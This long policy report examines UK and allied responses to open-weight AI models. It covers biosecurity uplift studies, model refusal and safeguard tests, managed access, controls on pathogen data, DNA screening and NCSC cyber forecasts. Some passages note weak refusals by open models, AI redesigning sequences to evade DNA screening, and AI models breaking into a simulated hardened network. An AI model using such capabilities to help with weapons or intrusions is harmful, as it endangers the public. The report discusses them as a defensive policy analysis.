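OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion and had set the threshold itself. The comparison may overstate how much danger gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the Chinese models in the same way, and those models may have been capable of more than their scores suggested. But the biology training set was small and the tools were basic, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also share the "boiling frog" worry about relying on marginal risk alone.

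The study produced another discouraging result for data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had no such cut. Reducing the material is a much weaker measure than removing it, so this result is only weak evidence about strict filters.

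The comparison is also out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, which beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. The results on agentic tasks were less conclusive. If open models trail closed ones by the four to eight months that AISI has reported for general ability, an open model would have reached the same level of knowledge between August and December 2026. This estimate is an extrapolation, and the gap in biology may be different.

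Among Chinese models, SecureBio's comparison with gpt-oss gives independent results for R1, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included. All three are much older than GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's cyber tests of these newer models can't replace the missing biology results.

Refusals by open-weight models offer little protection. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how 52 models respond to biology requests at several levels of risk. A handful of closed models had the strongest safeguards, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests. The results also showed that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions, so developers can't blame weak safeguards entirely on the need to serve honest scientists.

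### Laboratory skill as a barrier

Someone can know how an experiment works and still be unable to carry it out. Scientists call the missing part tacit knowledge: the skills that people learn through practice and seldom write down. If such skills are hard to acquire, a chatbot that scores well on written tests may add little danger. Chan and colleagues review the studies that compared people with and without help from a language model:

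| Study | What people did | Effect of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | 100 people answered questions about creating biological threats | At most a slight gain, not statistically significant |
| RAND exercise | Teams drew up attack plans | No significant difference in the plans' viability |
| Trial with mid-2025 chatbots | 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to virology | No significant gain in completing the tasks, but modest intermediate progress |
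| 2026 study of computer-based tasks | Novices worked through eight sets of biosecurity tasks | 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet |

The laboratory trial is the best evidence that hands-on skill still matters. In a separate test from 2025, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent on questions about solving virology laboratory problems, against 22.1 per cent for virologists within their own specialities. Yet in the trial, novices with chatbots from about the same time were not significantly better at completing real laboratory tasks. High scores like GPT-5.5's therefore do not prove that a model would enable an amateur to complete the physical work.

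The trial does not prove that chatbots are no help, either. With 153 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models have improved since. It tested only novices, and Chan and colleagues think people with some university training in biology may gain more because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that current models can already guide motivated users. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis with a similar conclusion, that the skill barrier is overstated. However, a beginner may not be able to follow guidance that an expert judges accurate.

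Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mainly because existing tests can reveal so little. Given that uncertainty, it considers Anthropic largely justified in adding stronger protections to a model. This reasoning is harder to apply to an open-weight model, because its developer cannot add protections later if a better trial finds a larger effect.

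Automation could weaken the barrier without anyone becoming more skilled. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which a small OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Other systems have planned and run chemistry experiments or grown cells with robotic equipment. An attacker would need access to such equipment, which is much harder to get than a copy of a model.

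The skill barrier is least reassuring for biological models, because the people best able to use them already have laboratory training. State programmes and other well-equipped groups may gain relatively less, since they start from a high level. But Chan and colleagues warn that even a small improvement for these groups could matter more than a large one for an amateur.

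## What biosecurity advisers have asked governments to do

Biosecurity advisers have concentrated on biological AI models, and few have asked governments to ban their release outright. They have proposed research into safeguards, checks on who can use the riskiest tools, controls on training data, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The UK government has acted most on safeguards research and DNA screening.

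### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's requests

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) asked the UK government to do three things. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, requested:

1. A regular risk assessment of biological tools, led by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with AISI reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts.
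2. Research into safeguards by AISI and by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. A safeguard might make a tool refuse to design a harmful sequence, or reserve some functions for certain users.
3. Guidelines for developers from DSIT, which developers would follow voluntarily at first.

CLTR thought nobody yet understood the risks or the remedies well enough to write a law of the right scope, so it did not ask for regulation. It proposed a literature review because it considered testing individual tools impractical.

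The closest published match to the first request is the Global Risk Index, which CLTR had to help produce itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since started to build its own capacity. Its job advertisement for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, describes someone who would evaluate specialised biological models, follow new ones and check whether good results on a computer hold up in the laboratory. AISI therefore plans to do the kind of testing that CLTR had thought impractical. The results would go to senior officials and "other trusted partners", so the public may not see them.

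The government has done more about the second request. AISI researchers worked on the October 2026 study of filtering viral proteins, and the new post covers access controls, monitoring and ways to limit what a model can do. UKRI's part is less clear. In its account of recent prevention work, the government credits UKRI with an updated statement on research that someone could misuse, but not with a safeguards programme.

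The third request seems to have had the least effect. The government has written guidance for buyers and sellers of synthetic DNA and for organisations that hold genomic data, but its published prevention plans include no guidance for developers of biological models.

### The Biological Security Strategy reports

The UK's 2023 Biological Security Strategy aims to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. The government's first progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), lists a permanent team that evaluates how advanced AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Officials had also worked with AI companies, which developed their own risk thresholds. For the following year, ministers promised "proportionate policy solutions" to the risks of combining engineering biology with new technologies. They proposed no rule on releasing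 models. According to a footnote, the government cannot disclose some of its work for national security reasons, so the report may be incomplete.

A year later, ministers sounded more worried, writing in the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report that the technology was moving "more rapidly than traditional policy frameworks can adapt". They planned to decide within a year whether to make DNA screening a legal duty, and to review whether to do the same with the guidance on genomic data. They also promised to "scope options to legislate", including on "dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities", meaning risks from capabilities that can be used for both good and harm.

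Of the plans for prevention, that last promise comes closest to limiting release. It is broad enough to cover publishing a model's weights, but it could also lead only to testing or user checks. Scoping options is an early step, and the Starmer government that made the promise has since left office.

### Managed access to biological tools

Managed access means giving a tool only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, set out a scheme for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. They based it partly on interviews about six existing or planned arrangements for sharing sensitive data and tools. The scheme has four levels of risk, and it is stricter about downloads than about use through an API:

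| Risk level | Example | Who can download the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
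| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Someone downloading a level 2 model would give an email address and show a connection to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, the developer might also hold a video call or check an identity document, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. At level 4, it would ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant, or contact a colleague who knew about it.

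The rules for API access are looser because the host might notice an unusual number of requests, or an attempt to design something related to a dangerous pathogen. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, while academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

Many of the general biological models that anyone can download today appear to fit level 2. Adopting the scheme would therefore change common practice, although most users would only have to fill in a registration form.

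The scheme is voluntary and relies on developers to apply it, hosting sites to run the checks and funders to pay. The costs include computing, staff to vet users and legal fees for licences. A university laboratory may struggle to keep the scheme running when people leave.

Models released under managed access can leak, like other gated downloads. The licence for a level 3 or 4 model would forbid sharing, but that gives the developer only a legal claim against a user who reposts the weights. Carter and Butchello suggest keeping riskier models on protected servers that prevent downloads. Since others can cheaply rebuild a small biological model from public code and data, a developer who wants to control the model may have to control the data too.

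### Controls on pathogen data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose doing this with five Biosecurity Data Levels. A version of the proposal by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues appeared in the journal *Science* in February 2026. The level depends on what a set of data could teach an AI model:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
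|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species or escape detection | Verified identity and hardware keys |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
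| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

Data at levels 3 and 4 would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which approved researchers bring their code. Only results that pass a check could leave. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. The system would also block the export of weights from models trained on the most hazardous data, so the scheme, which Bloomfield and colleagues present as a way to govern data, would also prevent the open release of those models.

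Below those levels, it could make open release easier to defend. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that securing the data needed to fine-tune a model for harm makes publishing the model less worrying.

They designed the scheme for the United States, where they want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board. Its rules would bind every scientist who produces the relevant data, including those in private companies and those without government grants. Until a law passes, research funders in the US or elsewhere could introduce rules of their own.

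Secure computing at the scale AI training needs is expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want public funding to build it. Scientists would also face delays. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, so the proposal includes guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. It would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because rapid sharing then does more good.

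The largest gap is that the rules would cover only new data, not the viral sequences already in public databases. The scheme would give more control over data from experiments that measure how changes to a virus affect its behaviour, since these data are costly to produce. Even that depends on the unproven assumption that models working from sequences alone will not generalise well. Some already predict how well viruses will replicate or spread, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if such models generalise well. Other countries with major biology laboratories would need similar rules, or researchers could work where the rules were looser.

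### Tests before release

A test is most useful before training, when a developer can still change the data or plan a hosted service. Carter and Butchello advise developers to consider the risks at that stage. They would rate a tool as higher risk if it used new experimental data, produced designs unlike anything in nature or worked across many organisms.

A thorough assessment also requires knowledge of how people develop biological weapons, who might try and what would stop them. Few academic developers have that knowledge or can pay for it. The companies and government laboratories that test their models have each used their own methods. AISI could do some of this work for universities, but developers can still publish a model without testing it or after ignoring the results.

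### Screening DNA orders

Screening comes later, when somebody tries to turn a design into physical material. Companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening appeals to middle powers because it doesn't depend on the model's developer, and applies equally to designs from a closed British model and an open Chinese one.

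The UK's Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts chaired by the minister Lord Vallance, recommended screening guidance, which DSIT published as *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The voluntary guidance covers everyone who buys or supplies this material in the UK. The government then surveyed how many organisations had adopted it. CLTR sits on the panel, and DSIT invited it to present its analysis of the costs and benefits of screening, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a record of Vallance's answer to a parliamentary question.

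DNA suppliers and their customers bear most of the burden of screening, since they have to provide and check information before an order goes ahead. Screening is also narrower than the other measures, because scientists can still publish and download models.

AI may make screening less reliable. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article, warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles a known threat but keeps its dangerous function. AI can also help someone split a design into orders that look harmless. Researchers from Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science tested this weakness, then restricted access to some of their data and tools because they could help people evade screening.

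A laboratory can also avoid the supplier by making DNA on its own machine. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argues that national and international rules do not adequately address these benchtop devices.

Screening nevertheless has unusually wide support. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also finds industry support for legal requirements and suggests that American rules on access to the US market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty.

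### Objections from open science

Academics who build biological models have practical reasons to publish them openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that these committees reward papers, open code and open weights. Persuading them to value open software took years, and most would not give similar credit for a managed release. Running a hosted service also costs money long after the model is finished. The academic admires NTI's proposal but doubts that university laboratories will widely adopt it.

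Many journals and funders add to the pressure by requiring scientists to share their data and tools so that others can check the work. Some of the people NTI interviewed had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. Interviewees also worried that checks on users would favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those at newer ones or in poorer countries. One said scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

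Carter and Butchello reply that open weights do not give every biologist access, because many lack the computing power or technical skill to run a model. A free hosted version would reach more of them. The code alone may be enough for a reviewer to judge a new method, and the scheme would treat peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as good reasons for fuller access. For fairness, they want clear and flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than software to decide. They ask funders to provide cheap or free hosting to developers who follow the scheme.

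Funders could solve the money problem if they chose to. Academic credit is harder to fix, because universities decide whom to promote and the framework's recommendations are for funders, developers and hosting platforms. A government could still influence academic credit through its own research funder. UKRI already sets expectations for the people it funds, and it could give a managed release the same credit as an open one when assessing grants. That would not affect private laboratories, which is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that bind everyone.

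### Advisers in other countries

Concern about AI and biology extends well beyond the UK. Signatories of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* include Yoshua Bengio in Canada, Sang Yup Lee in South Korea and Suryesh Namdeo in India, as well as researchers in China, Nigeria and Singapore. The statement calls on governments and others to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". It takes no position on publishing weights, and its signatories signed as individuals, so it is evidence of shared concern but not of national advice against open release.

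Some of the apparent agreement also comes from the same few people. Cassidy Nelson of CLTR co-wrote the 2024 requests, commented on NTI's framework and signed its statement. Toby Webster of RAND Europe led the Global Risk Index, commented on the same framework and co-wrote the data proposal with Aaron Maiwald, who led the study of filtered protein models. This overlap helps the proposals fit together, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

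Official cooperation has mostly concerned biological threats in general. The UK government has signed agreements on biological security with Japan and the United States, worked with Canada's public health agency on detecting engineered organisms, and proposed a G7 working group on biological weapons. It has also presented a paper on AI risks to the Australia Group, an international forum that coordinates export controls. The EU may set the rules on DNA orders for France and Germany. RAND has compared the costs and benefits of several options for EU policymakers without recommending one.

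### What governments have adopted

In the UK, most of the new money is for detecting and treating disease. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit laboratory, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are mainly contributing computing, model credits and access to their most capable systems. The laboratory will start with early warning of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Dobler's *Großbritannien gibt 720 Millionen Euro gegen KI-Risiken aus, am meisten für Biosicherheit* (2026) puts the UK's wider spending on AI risks at about €720 million, most of it for biosecurity.

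Other programmes have similar priorities. A research competition that the UK government (2026) presented to potential bidders has three themes: detecting outbreaks, using AI to develop tests and medicines, and improving protective equipment. None concerns safeguards for biological models. The government has also announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres. These investments would help against natural epidemics as well as attacks, so they are easier to justify than a restriction whose benefit depends on uncertain estimates of how much AI adds to the threat. They also don't need foreign developers to cooperate.

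A law on DNA orders is the most likely new restriction. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Star, August 2026) reported that ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation, and that one option was to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to verify that their customers were legitimate. Under such a law, a British university could still publish the weights of a biological model without seeking approval, but anyone who downloaded the model would find it harder to order the DNA for a dangerous design.

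## What intelligence and cyber agencies have warned

Biosecurity advisers have proposed limits on who can download some models. Cyber and intelligence agencies have given equally serious warnings about hacking, but their public advice is almost entirely about defending against attacks. In December 2026 the NCSC predicted that open-weight models would probably match the hacking ability of the best closed ones during 2027. It told British organisations to take what they could off the internet and to patch the rest within hours.

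### How the NCSC makes an assessment

The NCSC's formal forecasts come from a team called NCSC Assessment. The latest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), came out in November and looks ahead to 2028. The team combines classified intelligence with academic research, public sources and industry information, and aims to give ministers and officials independent judgements on which to base policy. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence, so they have to take the conclusions partly on trust. AISI's hacking tests are easier to examine because AISI publishes scores and costs.

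The team uses fixed words for probability. They come from a yardstick that analysts across the British government share, and the NCSC explained in its 2025 assessment that each term stands for a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40 to 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55 to 75% |
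| Highly likely | About 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

Terms such as "highly likely" describe how probable an event is, not how much damage it would do. Suppose the NCSC judges it highly likely that criminals will use AI in a certain kind of attack by 2028. One minor incident would make that forecast correct, whether the criminals had downloaded an open-weight model or tricked a closed one. A minister can therefore learn little from even a confident forecast about how much risk publishing a model's weights would add.

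In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. The 2025 assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, presented it at the agency's annual conference as a declassified intelligence assessment. According to Tech Monitor, it also forecast that AI tools would likely make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks would shrink further. These judgements are about AI as a whole and would hold even if every capable model were closed.

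### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to businesses dated 15 April, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks used to depend on a small number of highly skilled criminals. They warned that a new generation of AI models was becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses.

On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made a similar warning together in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Six people signed it:

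- Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre
- Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's NCSC
- Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- David Imbordino, director of the cyber security directorate at the US National Security Agency

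All except Andersen work within a signals intelligence agency, and the Australian and Canadian agencies answer to their countries' defence ministers. The statement is therefore a warning from the intelligence and, partly, defence communities, although its advice is for company boards.

The signatories expected leading AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They gave no test results or probabilities to support this. They asked leaders to take five practical steps, which they acknowledged were not new:

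1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Limit who can get into critical systems, and check users' identities properly.
5. Practise responding to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

They also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, for example to find flaws earlier and notice unusual network behaviour.

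The statement does not mention open-weight models or ask AI developers to limit what they release. It calls on vendors to act and says that technology should be secure by design, but that principle concerns flaws in products, not access to a model's weights. The prediction of "months" is similar to the time open models take to catch up with closed ones in hacking, but the signatories did not make that connection, and better closed models could fulfil the prediction on their own. The omission of open release is weak evidence of any single agency's view, because a joint statement can include only what all the signatories accept.

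Parliament's Treasury Committee followed up within days. Its chair wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 25 June about frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The NCSC replied on 16 July (*Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026), and the committee published both letters on 2 September. According to AISI, the models most capable at hacking have consistently been closed. An inquiry into frontier models is therefore not in itself an inquiry into open release.

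The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, had also written to the Bank of England on 25 June about frontier AI and cyber security. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, replied on 9 July that Hillier was right to note the risks. He referred the committee to the Bank's Financial Stability Report, published that week. Banks were a natural concern for the committee because it oversees financial policy. Their regulators can require them to improve their defences.

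### MI5 and the risk from terrorists

MI5, the UK's domestic security service, is more concerned with terrorists and hostile states than with routine cyber crime. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) includes the development of AI among the main threats that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, described in an annual speech on 13 October 2026. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that McCallum said AI was "supercharging" cyber security challenges and that terrorists were already using it to improve their ability to attack. McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre.

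A month later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited the speech in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). According to the committee, McCallum had described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Being interested in these uses is far from being able to carry them out, especially in biology, where a lack of laboratory skill still appears to hold novices back.

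The committee then said that Chinese companies were increasingly producing open-weight models, which are difficult to control after release. It did not attribute this point to McCallum. It also listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British AI policy. The MPs thus treated the release of weights as a problem for the government to address, going further than the agencies' public advice.

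### The forecasts to 2028

In its Annual Review, published on 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Ransomware attackers typically lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. The agency thought it equally likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure, and judged it highly likely that China intended to.

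The case for restricting open release on cyber grounds is mostly about criminals and weaker states. China has its own AI companies, so keeping a model's weights off the internet would probably do little to hold back Chinese intelligence services. A ransomware gang is more likely to depend on models built by others. It would benefit from a model that no company can monitor or withdraw, although the hacker who attacked at least 14 companies did so with closed models.

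*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne, the agency's chief executive, launched the review by warning that Britain could face an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. Horne said the danger came from old weaknesses that people could now find and exploit on a much larger scale, and that AI had not invented new ways to attack. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale.

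Horne blamed decades of "tech on the cheap", such as organisations keeping outdated systems running or putting off upgrades to save money; open release was not part of his explanation. The NCSC's announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), therefore calls for urgent investment in resilience.

Cyber attacks already cost British organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research that the NCSC quotes. A hypothetical 10% increase from AI would add almost £1.5 billion a year. Even a modest effect would therefore matter, but the existing losses are a reason to improve defences whether or not AI adds to them.

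### The December 2026 post on a step change

The NCSC did warn about open models on 1 December, when it responded to AISI's report that two closed OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. In a blog post by Peter Haigh, the NCSC called on organisations to reconsider their cyber risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it said open models would likely reach a comparable level of ability during 2027. A blog post is not a formal assessment, so "likely" may not have the precise meaning it has on the yardstick.

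This prediction supports an important part of the objectors' case. The NCSC accepts that an ability it considers serious will spread from models with a company in charge to models that anyone can download. But it uses the prediction to set a timetable for defenders, and treats the arrival of those open models as something to prepare for. KBY Technologies reports three priorities in its advice:

1. Organisations should start with systems connected to the internet. They should disconnect whatever does not need to be there, put many of the others behind identity checks, and patch within hours instead of days.
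2. They should replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Until then, they should assume that someone may already have broken into it.
3. They should strengthen the rest of their systems with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents.

The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of government-backed security standards. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, it added, but detection would help only if they responded in time. The agency said that Zero Energy was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It also warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

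Patching within hours will be difficult for many organisations. The Five Eyes statement acknowledged that some operational systems have long update cycles, and a hospital or power company may have to test updates before it can safely install them. If much of the economy can't meet the new standard by the time a comparable open model appears, better defence will still leave a large risk. That would strengthen the argument for also delaying release, at least where someone has the power to delay it.

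### Flaws found and attacks observed

By autumn 2026 there was plenty of evidence that people were finding and fixing flaws faster. Horne said that major technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Officials took this as a sign that the change they had predicted had begun. But Martin noted that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

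The Annual Review also says that the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. Most successful attacks used fairly familiar methods: exploiting known flaws in internet-facing systems, using stolen passwords or tricking people. In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through a public-facing application, a phishing message, a compromised account or a remote-access service.

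These figures provide little evidence about the strongest open models, because those models had only just come out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 five weeks before the NCSC's year ended, Z.AI published those of GLM-5.3 three days before, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later still. AI use can also be hard to spot in the record of an attack, since a break-in with a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or a model entered the password.

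A wave of patches can help attackers, who can compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, then target organisations that have not installed it. The NCSC found that even groups linked to foreign governments often used flaws that already had patches. Record numbers of fixes could therefore be followed by more attacks on organisations that are slow to update, and the lack of a rise by November does not rule that out.

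The agencies may also have expected too much too soon. In July 2026 Lawfare reported that open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert attackers and helping researchers find flaws, but that attackers could not simply tell a model to run a whole campaign. As long as that is true, the number of skilled people limits the number of attacks. If the agencies were only early, attacks should increase as open models become able to carry out long operations unaided. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's ranges suggest that open models are beginning to do this.

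NCSC officials have also differed in emphasis on who will benefit. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Unlike a criminal, for example, a company that gives an AI agent control of its network has to worry about the agent breaking something. Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep up.

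The Annual Review nevertheless concluded that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own their systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency added that defenders would need investment and discipline to use this advantage. Both views can be right if attackers benefit first and defenders catch up later. In that case, publishing a capable model's weights early would do more harm than publishing them after defenders had adapted.

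### Why the agencies concentrate on defence

The agencies' work suggests several reasons for this emphasis, though all are inferences. The simplest is that the NCSC's job is to advise organisations on protecting themselves, not to decide what AI companies may publish. But the NCSC also presses for policy changes, so this can't be the whole explanation. In 2025 it publicly called for a "strategic policy agenda" after efforts to deal with insecure technology had stalled. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argued that companies knew how to build secure products but had too little commercial incentive to do so. In its autumn 2026 budget, the government announced a consultation on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause.

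The difference may be that British law can affect companies that sell software in Britain but has little power over a company that posts weights online from Beijing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the same point about jurisdiction, noting that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, both open and closed. An agency that expects to have no say over a release has good reason to focus on preparing for it.

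Advice on defence also remains useful when forecasts are wrong. Disconnecting an old server helps against attackers using an open model, a closed model or no AI, and is worth doing whether open models reach the level of GPT-6 Astra in January 2027, in December or never. A call to delay a release would depend much more on accurate forecasts of the model's abilities and the timing.

The government also wants AI for its own defences. It has begun testing leading AI systems on its networks through Project DROMOS, which started as a four-week trial. Officials then extended it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The NCSC plans to use a new £70 million centre to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy. A further £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that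 detect and block attacks. The NCSC will supply the platform and intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents.

An agency that relies on open-source developers in this way might hesitate to call for broad limits on open AI, although a limit on only the most capable models would not necessarily affect those developers. The agency also has a reason to want open-weight models that British defenders can run themselves, because the US government briefly cut off foreign access to a closed American model in June 2026.

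## Official guidance on choosing and running open models

Cyber agencies also advise organisations that want to run AI models themselves. Their main guidance explains how to choose a model, check the file and limit the damage if something is wrong with it, and the agencies do not advise against using open-weight models in it.

A British hospital that wants a language model to summarise letters about its patients might choose an open-weight model so that the letters never leave its own servers. According to *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026), many organisations that adopt these models for similar reasons neglect the risks.

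### The main documents

The hospital could start with DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code with 13 principles that covers both proprietary and open-source models. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) later turned the code into a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the code's requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

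The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published separate guidance on AI supply chains, meaning the outside data, models, software, hardware and services that go into an AI system. In March 2026 it revised the guidance with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, adding advice on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform (Australian Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 2026, summary of changes). The joint guidance is advisory, and each organisation decides which measures matter most.

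The British code gives most duties to developers or to "system operators", the organisations that deploy a model. The hospital is an operator, and if it fine-tunes the model on its own letters it also becomes a developer, because DSIT's definition includes anyone who adapts a model. Many of the developers' duties, such as sending customers security fixes, depend on a continuing relationship that someone who downloads a model may not have. DSIT and ETSI both accept that some of these duties are "less applicable" to open-source models. In practice, the hospital has to do some of the work that a supplier would do for a hosted model.

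### Choosing a source

The hospital should decide whether it needs a model before looking for one. In May 2026 the NCSC advised organisations that wanted AI to search for software flaws to ask first what they were trying to achieve and whether AI was the best way to do it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. DSIT's code likewise requires a written account of the problem and the security risks.

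The joint guidance recommends using trusted providers that disclose the kinds of data they trained on, how they tested for safety and the model's limitations. Using such providers lowers the risk of installing a tampered model. The agencies still want organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted. They also advise checking who owns a supplier, since ownership can affect a product and may change, but they do not say which owners to avoid.

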